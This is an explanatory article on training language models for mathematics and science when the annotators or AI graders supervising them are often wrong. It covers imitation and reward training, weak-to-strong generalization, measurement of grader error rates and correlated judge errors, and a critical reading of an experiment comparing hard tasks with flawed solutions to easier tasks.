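# Training strong reasoners with non-expert annotators or existing AI models as supervisors

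## What it means to supervise a task you cannot reliably do

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train them further on particular tasks, which requires a supervisor, usually a paid annotator or another model, to supply answers, write example solutions or mark the model's attempts. This works well as long as the supervisor can do the task, but many supervisors cannot do competition mathematics or graduate science.

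An annotator with a good general education but no olympiad training will make many mistakes if a developer asks her to write solutions to olympiad problems or grade a model's solutions. As a grader, she may pass a false argument because it reads smoothly, or fail a sound one because it uses a theorem she doesn't know. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) ask what supervision average annotators and existing AI systems should provide for tasks that require expertise or daily practice they lack. They treat this weakness as a matter of degree, so one annotator might fail on 60% of the hard problems and another on 90%.

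A weak supervisor is a person or model that often gets the target task wrong but still supplies the labels, solutions or grades for training. The model being trained, called the student, is usually more capable than the supervisor once its abilities have been drawn out, so it seems odd at first that the supervisor could improve it.

### What the annotator can supply

For a given problem, the supervisor can write down a final answer, write a full worked solution, or grade the student's solution. A final answer, which may be a single number, is quick to record, and for an old competition problem she may be able to copy it from a published key. But it doesn't show the method, and a problem that asks for a proof has no such number. A worked solution shows the method but has many more places for errors. He et al. point out that two solutions with wrong final answers can differ greatly in quality,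 since one may contain a small calculation error in an otherwise coherent argument while the other relies on flawed logic throughout. To grade a solution, she only has to recognise whether it is correct. That is often easier than finding a correct solution, though on olympiad problems she may be unable to do either.

Imitation training uses worked solutions, while reward training uses final answers and grades. A program can turn final answers into grades by checking responses against them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, defines the reward as 1 if a response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Imitation training can also work when the supervisor provides only final answers, because a developer can have the student write many solutions, keep the ones whose final answer matches the reference, and train the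 student to imitate those.

### Imitation training

In imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning, the student is given a problem and a solution. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the solution (a word or a piece of one) more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses several training methods as one formula, in which they differ only in the source of the solutions and the weight on each token. For supervised fine-tuning, the weight is always 1.

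That constant weight is what makes weak supervision difficult. If an annotator writes a hundred solutions and sixty are wrong, the objective weights all hundred equally, with nothing to mark the wrong ones. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, concludes that human examples put a ceiling on what a student can reach by imitating them. This is too strong as a general rule, for reasons related to pretraining.

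### Reward training and the group average

In reward training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student writes its own solutions and a grader scores each as right or wrong. A right answer means little by itself, because the student almost always solves an easy problem. The training method therefore needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how well the student normally does on that problem. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network about the same size as the student. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves computing resources by taking the baseline from the student's other answers to the same question.

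The student first samples a group of answers to one problem, and the grader gives each a reward r. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative one. The method also limits how far a single update can move the student and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

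Suppose the student writes eight answers and two earn a reward. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each rewarded answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other six has (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from the unrewarded answers towards the rewarded ones.

The weights depend on how many answers succeed. If only one answer in eight earns a reward, its advantage rises to +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, the lone failure gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to questions whose answers vary little in correctness. When all eight answers succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing. For this reason, Rahman,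 Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, kept only problems that a student solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the rewards are correct. If the annotator's reference answer is wrong and two of the eight answers match it, those two get +1.73 and a correct solution in the same group gets −0.58. How much incorrect grading a student can receive and still improve depends on the kind of error.

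Reward training removes the need for worked solutions. DeepSeek-AI trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained base with no imitation stage. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward came from comparing each final answer with a known correct one, plus a small check on format. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are numbers, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An annotator who could not write one of those solutions could in principle have supervised the mathematical part of that run, provided she had the correct answers. Since DeepSeek-AI had them, the experiment is good evidence that a student can learn without demonstrations, but it did not test whether a student can learn without correct answers.

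R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, because the reward constrained almost nothing before the final answer. The company therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of example solutions in a conversational style and added further rounds of imitation. In practice, developers combine imitation with training on a reward, so a weak supervisor's errors may enter through both.

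### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

DeepSeek-AI's ceiling would hold if a student could do only what its labels demonstrated. But a pretrained model's training text probably included textbooks, solved exercises and forum threads on similar problems. The model may therefore already have some ability to solve olympiad problems, though it does not use it reliably when asked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) built on this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, arguing that a weak supervisor only has to elicit what a strong model already knows, without teaching it anything new. For example, a model that can write a complicated program should also have some internal grasp of whether the program does what the user wanted, and the labels need only direct training towards that grasp.

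Wrong labels need not ruin the training, as a toy example shows. Suppose an annotator marks claims about olympiad problems as true or false, half of the claims are true, and she errs at random 40% of the time. Answering truthfully matches 60% of her labels, while a rule unrelated to the truth matches about 50%. If the student model can already tell true claims from false ones, the truthful rule is the best simple fit to her labels, and a student that learns it will score far above 60% on a test with correct answers.

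A supervisor might label everything correctly except geometry problems, which she judges by whether the diagram looks convincing. This way of labelling fits her labels perfectly, and a capable student can learn it. So it matters whether the wrong labels follow a learnable pattern, as well as how many there are. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Their students did copy some errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones.

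Several results suggest that the ability is there before supervision begins. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters, came close to full fine-tuning on many language tasks. A more striking case comes from mathematics, where Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with heavy mathematical pretraining, on eight problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, its accuracy on the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH-500 had risen by 29.7 percentage points. Eight problems are too few to teach that much mathematics. Part of the gain may come only from learning to present answers in the form the grader expects, but that too draws out an ability rather than adding one. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well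 as correct ones, which is hard to explain if the rewards supplied the knowledge.

Weak labels cannot draw out an ability the student lacks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lacks the extra mathematical training, gained 10.8 points on the same benchmark from eight problems. On a set of graph puzzles, a kind of task that is rare in pretraining text, the smallest models in the study solved nothing in 16 attempts, so Rahman and colleagues left them out of that part of the work. They had to because, under the GRPO formula, every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group fail, so reward training can only favour answers the student already writes occasionally. To teach a missing ability, a supervisor has to show the student the missing steps in correct worked solutions, which are the labels our annotator is least able to write. Whether she is good enough may therefore depend on whether the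 student already has the ability.

The two cases are hard to separate. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on the AIME, so it was already finding some right answers, and over 10,400 training steps it developed long solutions in which it checked and revised its own work. DeepSeek-AI describes this as the emergence of new reasoning capabilities. One could equally say that training made the model do reliably what the base model did occasionally, and the scores are consistent with both descriptions. A developer with a weak supervisor can ask a narrower question, which is whether the student ever reaches the right answer unaided.

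### Small models in place of weak people

Experiments with real annotators are slow and expensive, and they need problems that the annotators get wrong but the researchers can check. Burns and colleagues proposed using a small model in place of the weak human, and much later work has done the same. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels, record its predictions on new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those predictions, including the mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. The experiment can be run with any pair of models on any task with known answers.

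He et al. instead built their weak supervisors by replacing a chosen share of correct solutions with wrong ones, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, which gives precise control over the supervisor's quality. However, the wrong solutions to the hard problems came from GPT-4o, so an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time in that experiment makes the kinds of mistakes GPT-4o makes. It is an open question whether a tired graduate with no olympiad training makes similar mistakes.

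Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of a human supervisor, and they gave two reasons their results might look too good. First, pretraining text is full of human writing, so a strong model may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including human errors, but it has had far less practice predicting a small model's errors. A student might therefore copy a human supervisor more easily than it copies a small model, and the experiments would understate that danger. Second, the student has probably seen tasks like the test tasks performed at a human level during pretraining, which could make its ability easier to draw out than an ability that no human text displays. As a check, they suggested having third-grade children label data for a strong model.

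The usual set-up also leaves out unfamiliarity. In most small-model experiments, the supervisor learned its task on the same kind of data that it later labels. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans because they come from a different machine. They used a weak image classifier that had learned from ordinary photographs to label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student trained on those labels ended up worse than its supervisor. An annotator who learned mathematics at school and now labels olympiad problems is in much the same position as the radiologist, though the 11-in-19 proportion may not carry over from image recognition to mathematics.

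### Performance gap recovered

To compare such experiments, researchers need to measure how far a student surpasses its supervisor. Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) using three test scores: the supervisor's, the student's after training on the supervisor's labels, and the student's after training on clean labels, which someone has checked against a trusted answer.

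PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (clean-label score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the clean-label version 80, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as clean ones, and 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor. In their language-task experiments, Burns and colleagues typically measured a PGR of about 0.5 with plain fine-tuning. The value can be negative, as it was for Jeon and colleagues on those 11 corruptions.

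PGR is sensitive to small differences when the supervisor's score is close to the clean-label score. If the supervisor scores 78, the student 79 and the clean-label model 80, a single point gives a PGR of 0.5. Calculating the denominator also requires clean labels, which researchers have in an experiment but a developer with only a weak supervisor lacks. Finally, the formula leaves out the student's score before training. If the student in the first example could already score 74 with a well-written prompt, its PGR would still be 0.6 even though training on the weak labels lowered its score by two points.

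## Measuring how unreliable the supervisor is

A developer who cannot afford clean labels for a whole training set may still be able to afford them for a few hundred tasks, which is enough for a rough estimate of how unreliable the supervisor is. The annotator labels this calibration set without seeing the trusted answers, and the developer then compares her labels with those answers. Ideally, the tasks are mixed in with her ordinary work so that she takes no extra care over them. They should come from the same source as the tasks she will label for training, because her accuracy on school algebra is a poor guide to her accuracy on olympiad geometry.

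### Error rates from a calibration set

If the annotator writes solutions, the developer computes her outcome error rate, the share of solutions whose final answer is wrong. Counting the faulty steps in each solution would reveal more, but a specialist would have to read every line.

When a supervisor grades the student's solutions, her false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions she accepts, and her false negative rate is the share of right solutions she rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors in reward training, combines these into one number, J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates. J equals the chance that she accepts a right solution minus the chance that she accepts a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader who tosses a coin.

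*Beyond Case Law* (2026) has figures that show the calculation. A language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and two of the researchers rated the same answers. As shares of all answers, the verdicts were:

| | Human raters: right | Human raters: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The false positive rate is 0.9/28.0, or 3.2%, and the false negative rate is 10.8/72.0, or 15%, so J is about 0.82. Overall agreement is a worse measure because lenient graders can score well on it. A grader who passed every answer would agree with the raters 72% of the time but have a J of 0. The raters could do the job without legal training because they had an official answer to each question.

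A judge with low error rates can still produce bad labels when the student is usually wrong. In the table, only 1.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, grades a student that solves one problem in ten. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 85 of the 100 right ones and about 29 of the 900 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the accepted solutions are wrong.

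The developer can also use these rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate. The judge passed 62.1% of the answers. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J gives (0.621 − 0.032)/0.818 = 0.72, which is the share that the human raters passed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a fuller version of this correction, in which the judge's rates can differ between groups of outputs.

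### Skilled non-experts on graduate science

The best-known measurement of how people perform outside their field comes from GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled non-experts then tried each question. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes the non-experts as PhD candidates in other domains. They had unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers. They spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, according to a post by a GPQA co-author on an NYU site.

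The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%. Since each question has four options, guessing alone would give 25%. A person who knew the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 34%, so half an hour of searching helped the non-experts very little. They were probably better qualified than most paid annotators. If they supplied final answers as supervisors, their outcome error rate would be 66%. GPQA did not test how well they would have graded someone else's worked solution.

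Current models do much better. Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a model evaluation company, describes these as the questions that the specialists answered correctly and most non-experts did not. In June 2026, LabIndex, a benchmark catalogue, listed 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 93.5% for GPT-5.5, against 81.3% for the specialists. The selection rule favours the specialists, because a question that both of them got wrong could not enter the subset. For short graduate science questions, a developer would now get far fewer wrong answers from a model than from a well-educated person outside the field. Grading long solutions is harder for models, particularly when they have no answer to check against.

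### Grading without an answer key

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models grade solutions. They collected about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, all with known answers, and had 15 models attempt each problem 64 times. Every model then graded a sample of solutions from all 15, with equal numbers right and wrong where possible. The graders saw only the problem and the solution, wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

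Gupta and Joshi report that the graders in this study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The graders' written reasoning suggests this happened because they tended to solve each problem themselves and compare results, so a grader that reached the wrong answer would reject a correct one. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false negatives contained such a mistake. More than half therefore had some other cause, but the figure is direct evidence that a judge is least reliable on questions it cannot answer. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Krumdick and colleagues that a judge's performance changed significantly with its ability to answer the question.

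Using a more capable grader only partly fixes this. Across all problems, models that solved more also graded better. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in only 10–30% of attempts, the graders' balanced accuracy soon levelled off at around 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it levelled off at about 0.30. On hard reasoning problems, the graders did worse than chance, which makes J negative.

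Graders caught fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, while the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J on Qwen3-32B's solutions could therefore be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one. Weak models make errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads like a correct one.

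This is a problem for anyone training a student, because the student is supposed to become a stronger solver. A grader that looks adequate on the student's first attempts may miss most of its errors later. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the student's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also point out that the fall from 68% to 17% comes from comparing different models, and that no one has directly measured how such a fall unfolds during reward training. The experiment's models are now old, but the main trends held when Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of it with reasoning models and a 235-billion-parameter model.

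Human annotators can also mistake a polished answer for a correct one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 737 free-text legal questions to 15 models. They scored each answer for relevance, meaning how directly it addressed the question, and separately for correctness, meaning how well it agreed with an expert's answer. Models that scored higher on relevance tended to score lower on correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Qwen2.5-72B gave the most relevant answers but ranked among the lower models for correctness. Fifteen models is a small sample, and other language models assigned both scores. Still, an annotator without legal training who approves answers because they sound responsive would have a high false positive rate on this material.

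### Grading legal and professional work

A written legal judgment has no final number that a grader could check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The official examining committee marked the models' papers. All three models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none reached the pass mark on the judgment.

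The team also had a language model grade the judgments, and its grades often differed from the committee's, even though the method gives the judge a reference answer. The team's own earlier measurements on past exams had looked satisfactory. Three models and one exam are too few to estimate an error rate, but in this case the developer's private grading gave a better impression than the specialists' verdict.

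Model judges did better in other comparisons. In *QuArch* (2025), 11 specialists in computer architecture graded 925 answers to open questions. A third specialist settled 84 of them, which implies that the first two agreed on about 91%. A model judge matched the specialists' consensus on 89.4%. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts marked responses to 101 professional tasks. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the three model judges agreed with the experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other, at about 0.60.

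The *PRBench* judges had an easier job than the Polish one, because they only had to decide whether a response met each criterion on a list. On essays from the Thai bar exam, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that model judges agreed easily on the mechanical parts of the marking scheme and disagreed on the parts that need interpretation. Model judges seem to do well where an expert has already turned the decision into a checklist. So if an annotator will work without a checklist, the developer should measure her reliability without one.

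### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

A developer with no trusted answers might ask several supervisors and accept a label when they agree. This works if their errors are independent. Nine supervisors who are each right two-thirds of the time would then almost never all choose the same wrong label.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether AI judges make independent errors, using nine models from seven model families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. A majority vote of independent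 judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. Each judge has a record of 1s for wrong labels and 0s for right ones, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' records. For k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/φ, here about 2.6. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. When all nine chose the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

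A developer can apply the formula to her own annotators. Suppose two of them label the same 200 calibration tasks and each gets 60 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 18 tasks. If they are both wrong on 45, φ is (0.225 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.64, and the pair is worth about 1.2 votes.

Models also make the same mistakes on specialist questions, not just on Kohli's sentence pairs, which ordinary readers can judge and which deliberately include many that people disagree on. On 305 multiple-choice questions in Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of their 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

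Shared errors may be a bigger problem with better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A model that grades another model will pass its mistakes if it shares the misconceptions behind them. Asking the same judge twice is also no substitute for a second opinion. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

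### Errors in the trusted answers

All of these calculations assume that the trusted answers are right, but specialists make mistakes too. The GPQA specialists disagreed with the question's writer 35% of the time. They admitted their own mistake in a quarter of those cases, which leaves 26% of the questions that may be flawed. In his NYU post, the GPQA author estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in the Diamond subset are sound, and guesses that the true share is towards the top of that range.

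Other expert-written tests have similar problems. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the company FutureHouse noticed the errors in these answers when it ran its literature-search agent on the exam. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). After the correction, models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. So a flawed calibration set may still show which of two supervisors is better, while giving misleading figures for both.

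The distortion can be severe when one kind of solution is rare. Suppose a specialist marks 1,000 student solutions, of which 100 are right, and she misjudges 5% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. She marks 95 right solutions and 45 wrong ones as right. A perfect grader would reject those 45 and so appear to have a false negative rate of 45/140, or 32%. Shared errors instead make an annotator look more reliable than they are. If the specialist and the annotator fall for the same plausible argument, the annotator's mistake counts as a success in the calibration set.

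A second specialist should review every item on which the supervisor and the answer key disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, to catch errors the two share. Items that nearly every supervisor fails are also worth checking. Specialists had reviewed every question in the Colombian benchmark, and 93% of the approved questions were edited at least once, yet one still offered "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer. It was among the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Others among those ten were sound but relied on a document that the models had not received, so a high failure rate alone doesn't justify deleting an item.

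### How many tasks to check

Suppose the annotator grades 100 calibration solutions without a mistake. If her true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Her true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of solutions graded, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 solutions graded without a mistake.

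An annotator's estimated error rate is less certain when she makes some mistakes than when she makes none. Thirty errors in 100 checks give an estimate of 30% with a margin of about nine percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 checks.

The false positive rate is also estimated only from the wrong solutions, and the false negative rate only from the right ones. If the annotator grades 200 solutions by a student that is right 85% of the time, she sees only 30 wrong ones. Even if she rejects all 30, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of almost 10%. The developer can avoid this by choosing solutions so that right and wrong ones are about equally common, as Zhou and colleagues did. Small samples also limit a breakdown by topic, which is the natural way to find out whether the annotator's errors follow a pattern. A hundred checks spread evenly over ten topics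 leave ten for each, and finding no errors in ten checks is compatible with an error rate of 26%.

Grading several solutions to one problem adds less information than grading solutions to different problems, because a grader who misunderstands a problem will tend to misjudge all of its solutions. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem. At that correlation, the formula for effective votes makes eight gradings equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, so 800 gradings spread over 100 problems would provide about as much information as 170 gradings of separate problems. New problems are therefore more informative than extra solutions to old ones, but they cost more. GPQA took roughly two hours of paid time per question at almost $100 an hour, so 300 new questions at that rate would cost about $60,000. Old competition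 problems with published answers are much cheaper. If the supervisor is a model, however, those answers may have been in its pretraining data, in which case its measured error rate will be too low.

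## Choosing what to label: hard tasks with bad solutions or easier tasks with good ones

A calibration set will usually show that the annotator does well on some kinds of problem and badly on others, so the developer has to decide which kinds to give her. Olympiad problems match what the student has to learn, but most of her solutions to them will be wrong. She will solve most easier problems correctly, but those solutions may not teach the student enough.

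He et al. directly compared hard problems with bad solutions to easier problems with good ones. They found that the hard problems were the better choice, even when 90% of the solutions had wrong final answers. This result depends on what the wrong solutions look like. Earlier studies had favoured easy problems.

### How the experiment worked

The hard problems came from collections of high-school, competition and college-entrance mathematics with worked solutions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted two or three subtasks from each problem and its solution. Subtasks are easier problems whose solutions form part of the full solution. For example, one hard problem is to find the values of m for which the equation x² + (m − 1)x + 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 2. Its first subtask is to find when the discriminant is non-negative, and its second is to find when the left-hand side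 is non-negative at x = 2. GPT-4o-mini then removed subtasks that lacked necessary information, took fewer than three steps or only changed the numbers in the original. This left 42,274 hard tasks and 67,328 subtasks.

The researchers obtained wrong solutions by having a language model attempt every problem three times, and they kept only the problems it got wrong at least once. They could then set the outcome error rate separately for the hard tasks and the subtasks by replacing correct solutions with wrong ones. When all three attempts failed, a model rewrote the original correct solution in the style of the wrong ones so that the student would not learn two different styles.

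The student was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers first trained it on 164,162 easier problems, including those from the three lower levels of the MATH benchmark. They then trained it to imitate the solutions in one version of the hard tasks or the subtasks. They tested each resulting student on 500 MATH problems, 213 olympiad problems, 163 problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, 220 from the American SAT and 118 from the Chinese college entrance exam.

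Training on hard tasks with 90% wrong answers beat training on subtasks with 10% wrong answers by about 11 points on MATH and 16.9 points on the Chinese exam. The error rate mattered surprisingly little. MATH accuracy differed by 4.6 points between the best and worst versions of the hard tasks, and by 9.4 points between those of the subtasks.

A score on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points either way, because a different 500 problems would give a different score. That could explain the 4.6-point spread, but not the 11-point lead. On the 118 Chinese problems, the margin is about nine points. He and colleagues report a single score for each condition, without repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell how much retraining the same student would change the results.

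### Wrong answers with mostly sound steps

He and colleagues explain the result by examining the steps in the wrong solutions. They define the step error rate as the average share of steps in a solution that are illogical or irrelevant. A step that correctly carries forward an earlier wrong value doesn't count as an error.

One of their examples is about a triangle ABC with centroid G and side lengths a, b and c opposite A, B and C. The vectors GA, GB and GC run from the centroid to the corners and satisfy (a/5)GA + (b/7)GB + (c/8)GC = 0. The task is to find angle B.

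Llama-3-70B, a larger model in the same family as the student, got the first step right. The vectors from a triangle's centroid to its vertices always add up to zero, so a/5, b/7 and c/8 must be equal and the sides are in the ratio 5:7:8. The model then applied the law of cosines but wrote c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos B, which should end in cos C. With sides of 5, 7 and 8, this becomes 64 = 74 − 70 cos B, so cos B = 1/7 and B is about 82°. The correct formula for B, b² = a² + c² − 2ac cos B, gives 49 = 89 − 80 cos B, so cos B = 1/2 and B = 60°.

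The researchers found one faulty step among the 11 in Llama's solution, a step error rate of 9.1%. On the same problem, a March 2024 version of Cohere's Command-R made six errors in nine steps. It introduced arrows from a point H that it never defined and gave a final answer of 12°. Both answers are wrong, but a student could learn most of a usable method from Llama's solution and almost nothing from Command-R's.

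A solution with the right answer can also contain a faulty step. In the reference solution to the quadratic problem above, one step requires the left-hand side to be non-negative at x = 2, which would mean m ≥ −3/2. The step is wrong, because at m = −2 the equation does have a solution between 0 and 2, but the final answer, m ≤ −1, is still correct. So even a training set with an outcome error rate of 0% can contain bad reasoning.

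### Comparing teachers with similar outcome error rates

To test whether faulty steps matter, He and colleagues used four other models as teachers and had each write one solution to every hard task. The researchers then read 60 wrong solutions from each teacher and counted the steps by hand.

| Teacher | Outcome error rate | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | set by the researchers | 11.7% |
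| Llama-3-70B | 81.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% |
| Command-R (August 2024) | 87.7% | 40.0% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | 91.3% | 62.6% |

A student trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 90% of which had wrong answers, scored 44.8% on MATH. A student trained on solutions from the August Command-R, a slightly smaller share of which had wrong answers, scored 32.8%. A student trained on Llama-3-70B's solutions did worse than one trained on GPT-4o-mini solutions that all had wrong answers.

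These figures also suggest that hard tasks lose their advantage on MATH by a step error rate of 40%. A lead of about 11 points for hard tasks over subtasks implies that the student trained on subtasks scored roughly 34%, slightly above the student trained on the August Command-R's solutions. With the March Command-R as teacher, training on hard tasks produced lower scores than training on subtasks in four of the five tests.

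The step counts are rough. In GPT-4o-mini's solution to the centroid problem, the researchers marked a step as wrong although its conclusion holds for any triangle, then accepted the last step, which states without any calculation that B is 90°. In a trigonometry problem that gives sin(α − π/6) = 1/3, they faulted GPT-4o-mini for treating sin α as 1/3 but accepted the same mistake from the August Command-R. Such errors can't explain a gap as large as 11.7% against 40.0%, but they make the smaller gaps in the middle of the table hard to trust. They also suggest that a developer who plans to count steps needs someone good at the subject to do it.

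A more serious difficulty is that the teachers differ in other ways. Their solutions vary in layout, length and completeness, and one of the published Command-R examples breaks off in the middle of a calculation. Their correct solutions are also distributed differently across problems. In the GPT-4o-mini data, the researchers chose how many correct solutions to include, whereas Command-R probably got the easiest problems right and left the student with no good examples of the hardest. He et al. propose a cleaner test, inserting extra faulty steps into one teacher's solutions. Until someone does this, the step error rate is best treated as a good predictor of the student's performance rather than a proven cause.

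### Why the hard tasks may have won

He and colleagues took care that the subtasks covered only material from the hard tasks, but they didn't equalise the amount of text. Solutions to the hard tasks averaged about 13.0 steps, and solutions to the subtasks about 6.0. The hard set therefore contained roughly 550,000 steps and the subtask set only about 400,000, even though the subtask set had more problems.

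In the researchers' sample, wrong solutions averaged 1.36 faulty steps for hard tasks and 1.14 for subtasks. If correct solutions are about as long as wrong ones and contain no faulty steps, the hard set with 90% wrong answers had about 500,000 correct steps, while the subtask set with 10% wrong answers had about 390,000. This difference may be enough to explain why the hard set worked better.

Length could also matter because a student that imitates six-step solutions may learn to stop after about six steps, which is too early for most of the test problems. The researchers checked whether the subtasks were worded differently from the hard tasks, and found that rewriting them in the same style hardly changed their measured similarity. However, they checked only the questions, not the solutions.

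The student's earlier training also gave the hard tasks an advantage. It had already trained on 164,162 easier problems, so it probably had little left to learn from short ones. A student without that preparation might gain more from subtasks. The experiment covered only one student, one subject and imitation training, so it can't settle these questions.

The paper also has inconsistencies. GPT-4o wrote the wrong solutions to the hard tasks according to the description of the method, but GPT-4o-mini wrote them according to the later analysis. The step error rate of 11.7% is for GPT-4o-mini, so if GPT-4o wrote the solutions, nobody has measured the step error rate of the data behind the main result. The March Command-R has an outcome error rate of 91.3% in one place and 87.7% in another, probably because someone copied the August version's figure. Finally, six of 60 supposedly wrong solutions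 to hard tasks failed a hand check, mostly because they were correct.

### Adding subtasks to hard tasks

A developer doesn't have to choose one kind of task. He and colleagues also trained students on hard tasks and subtasks together, with these average scores over the five tests:

| Wrong answers in the hard tasks | Hard tasks alone | With subtasks, 10% wrong | With subtasks, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
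| 20% | 32.9 | 33.6 | 35.2 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 80% | 33.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

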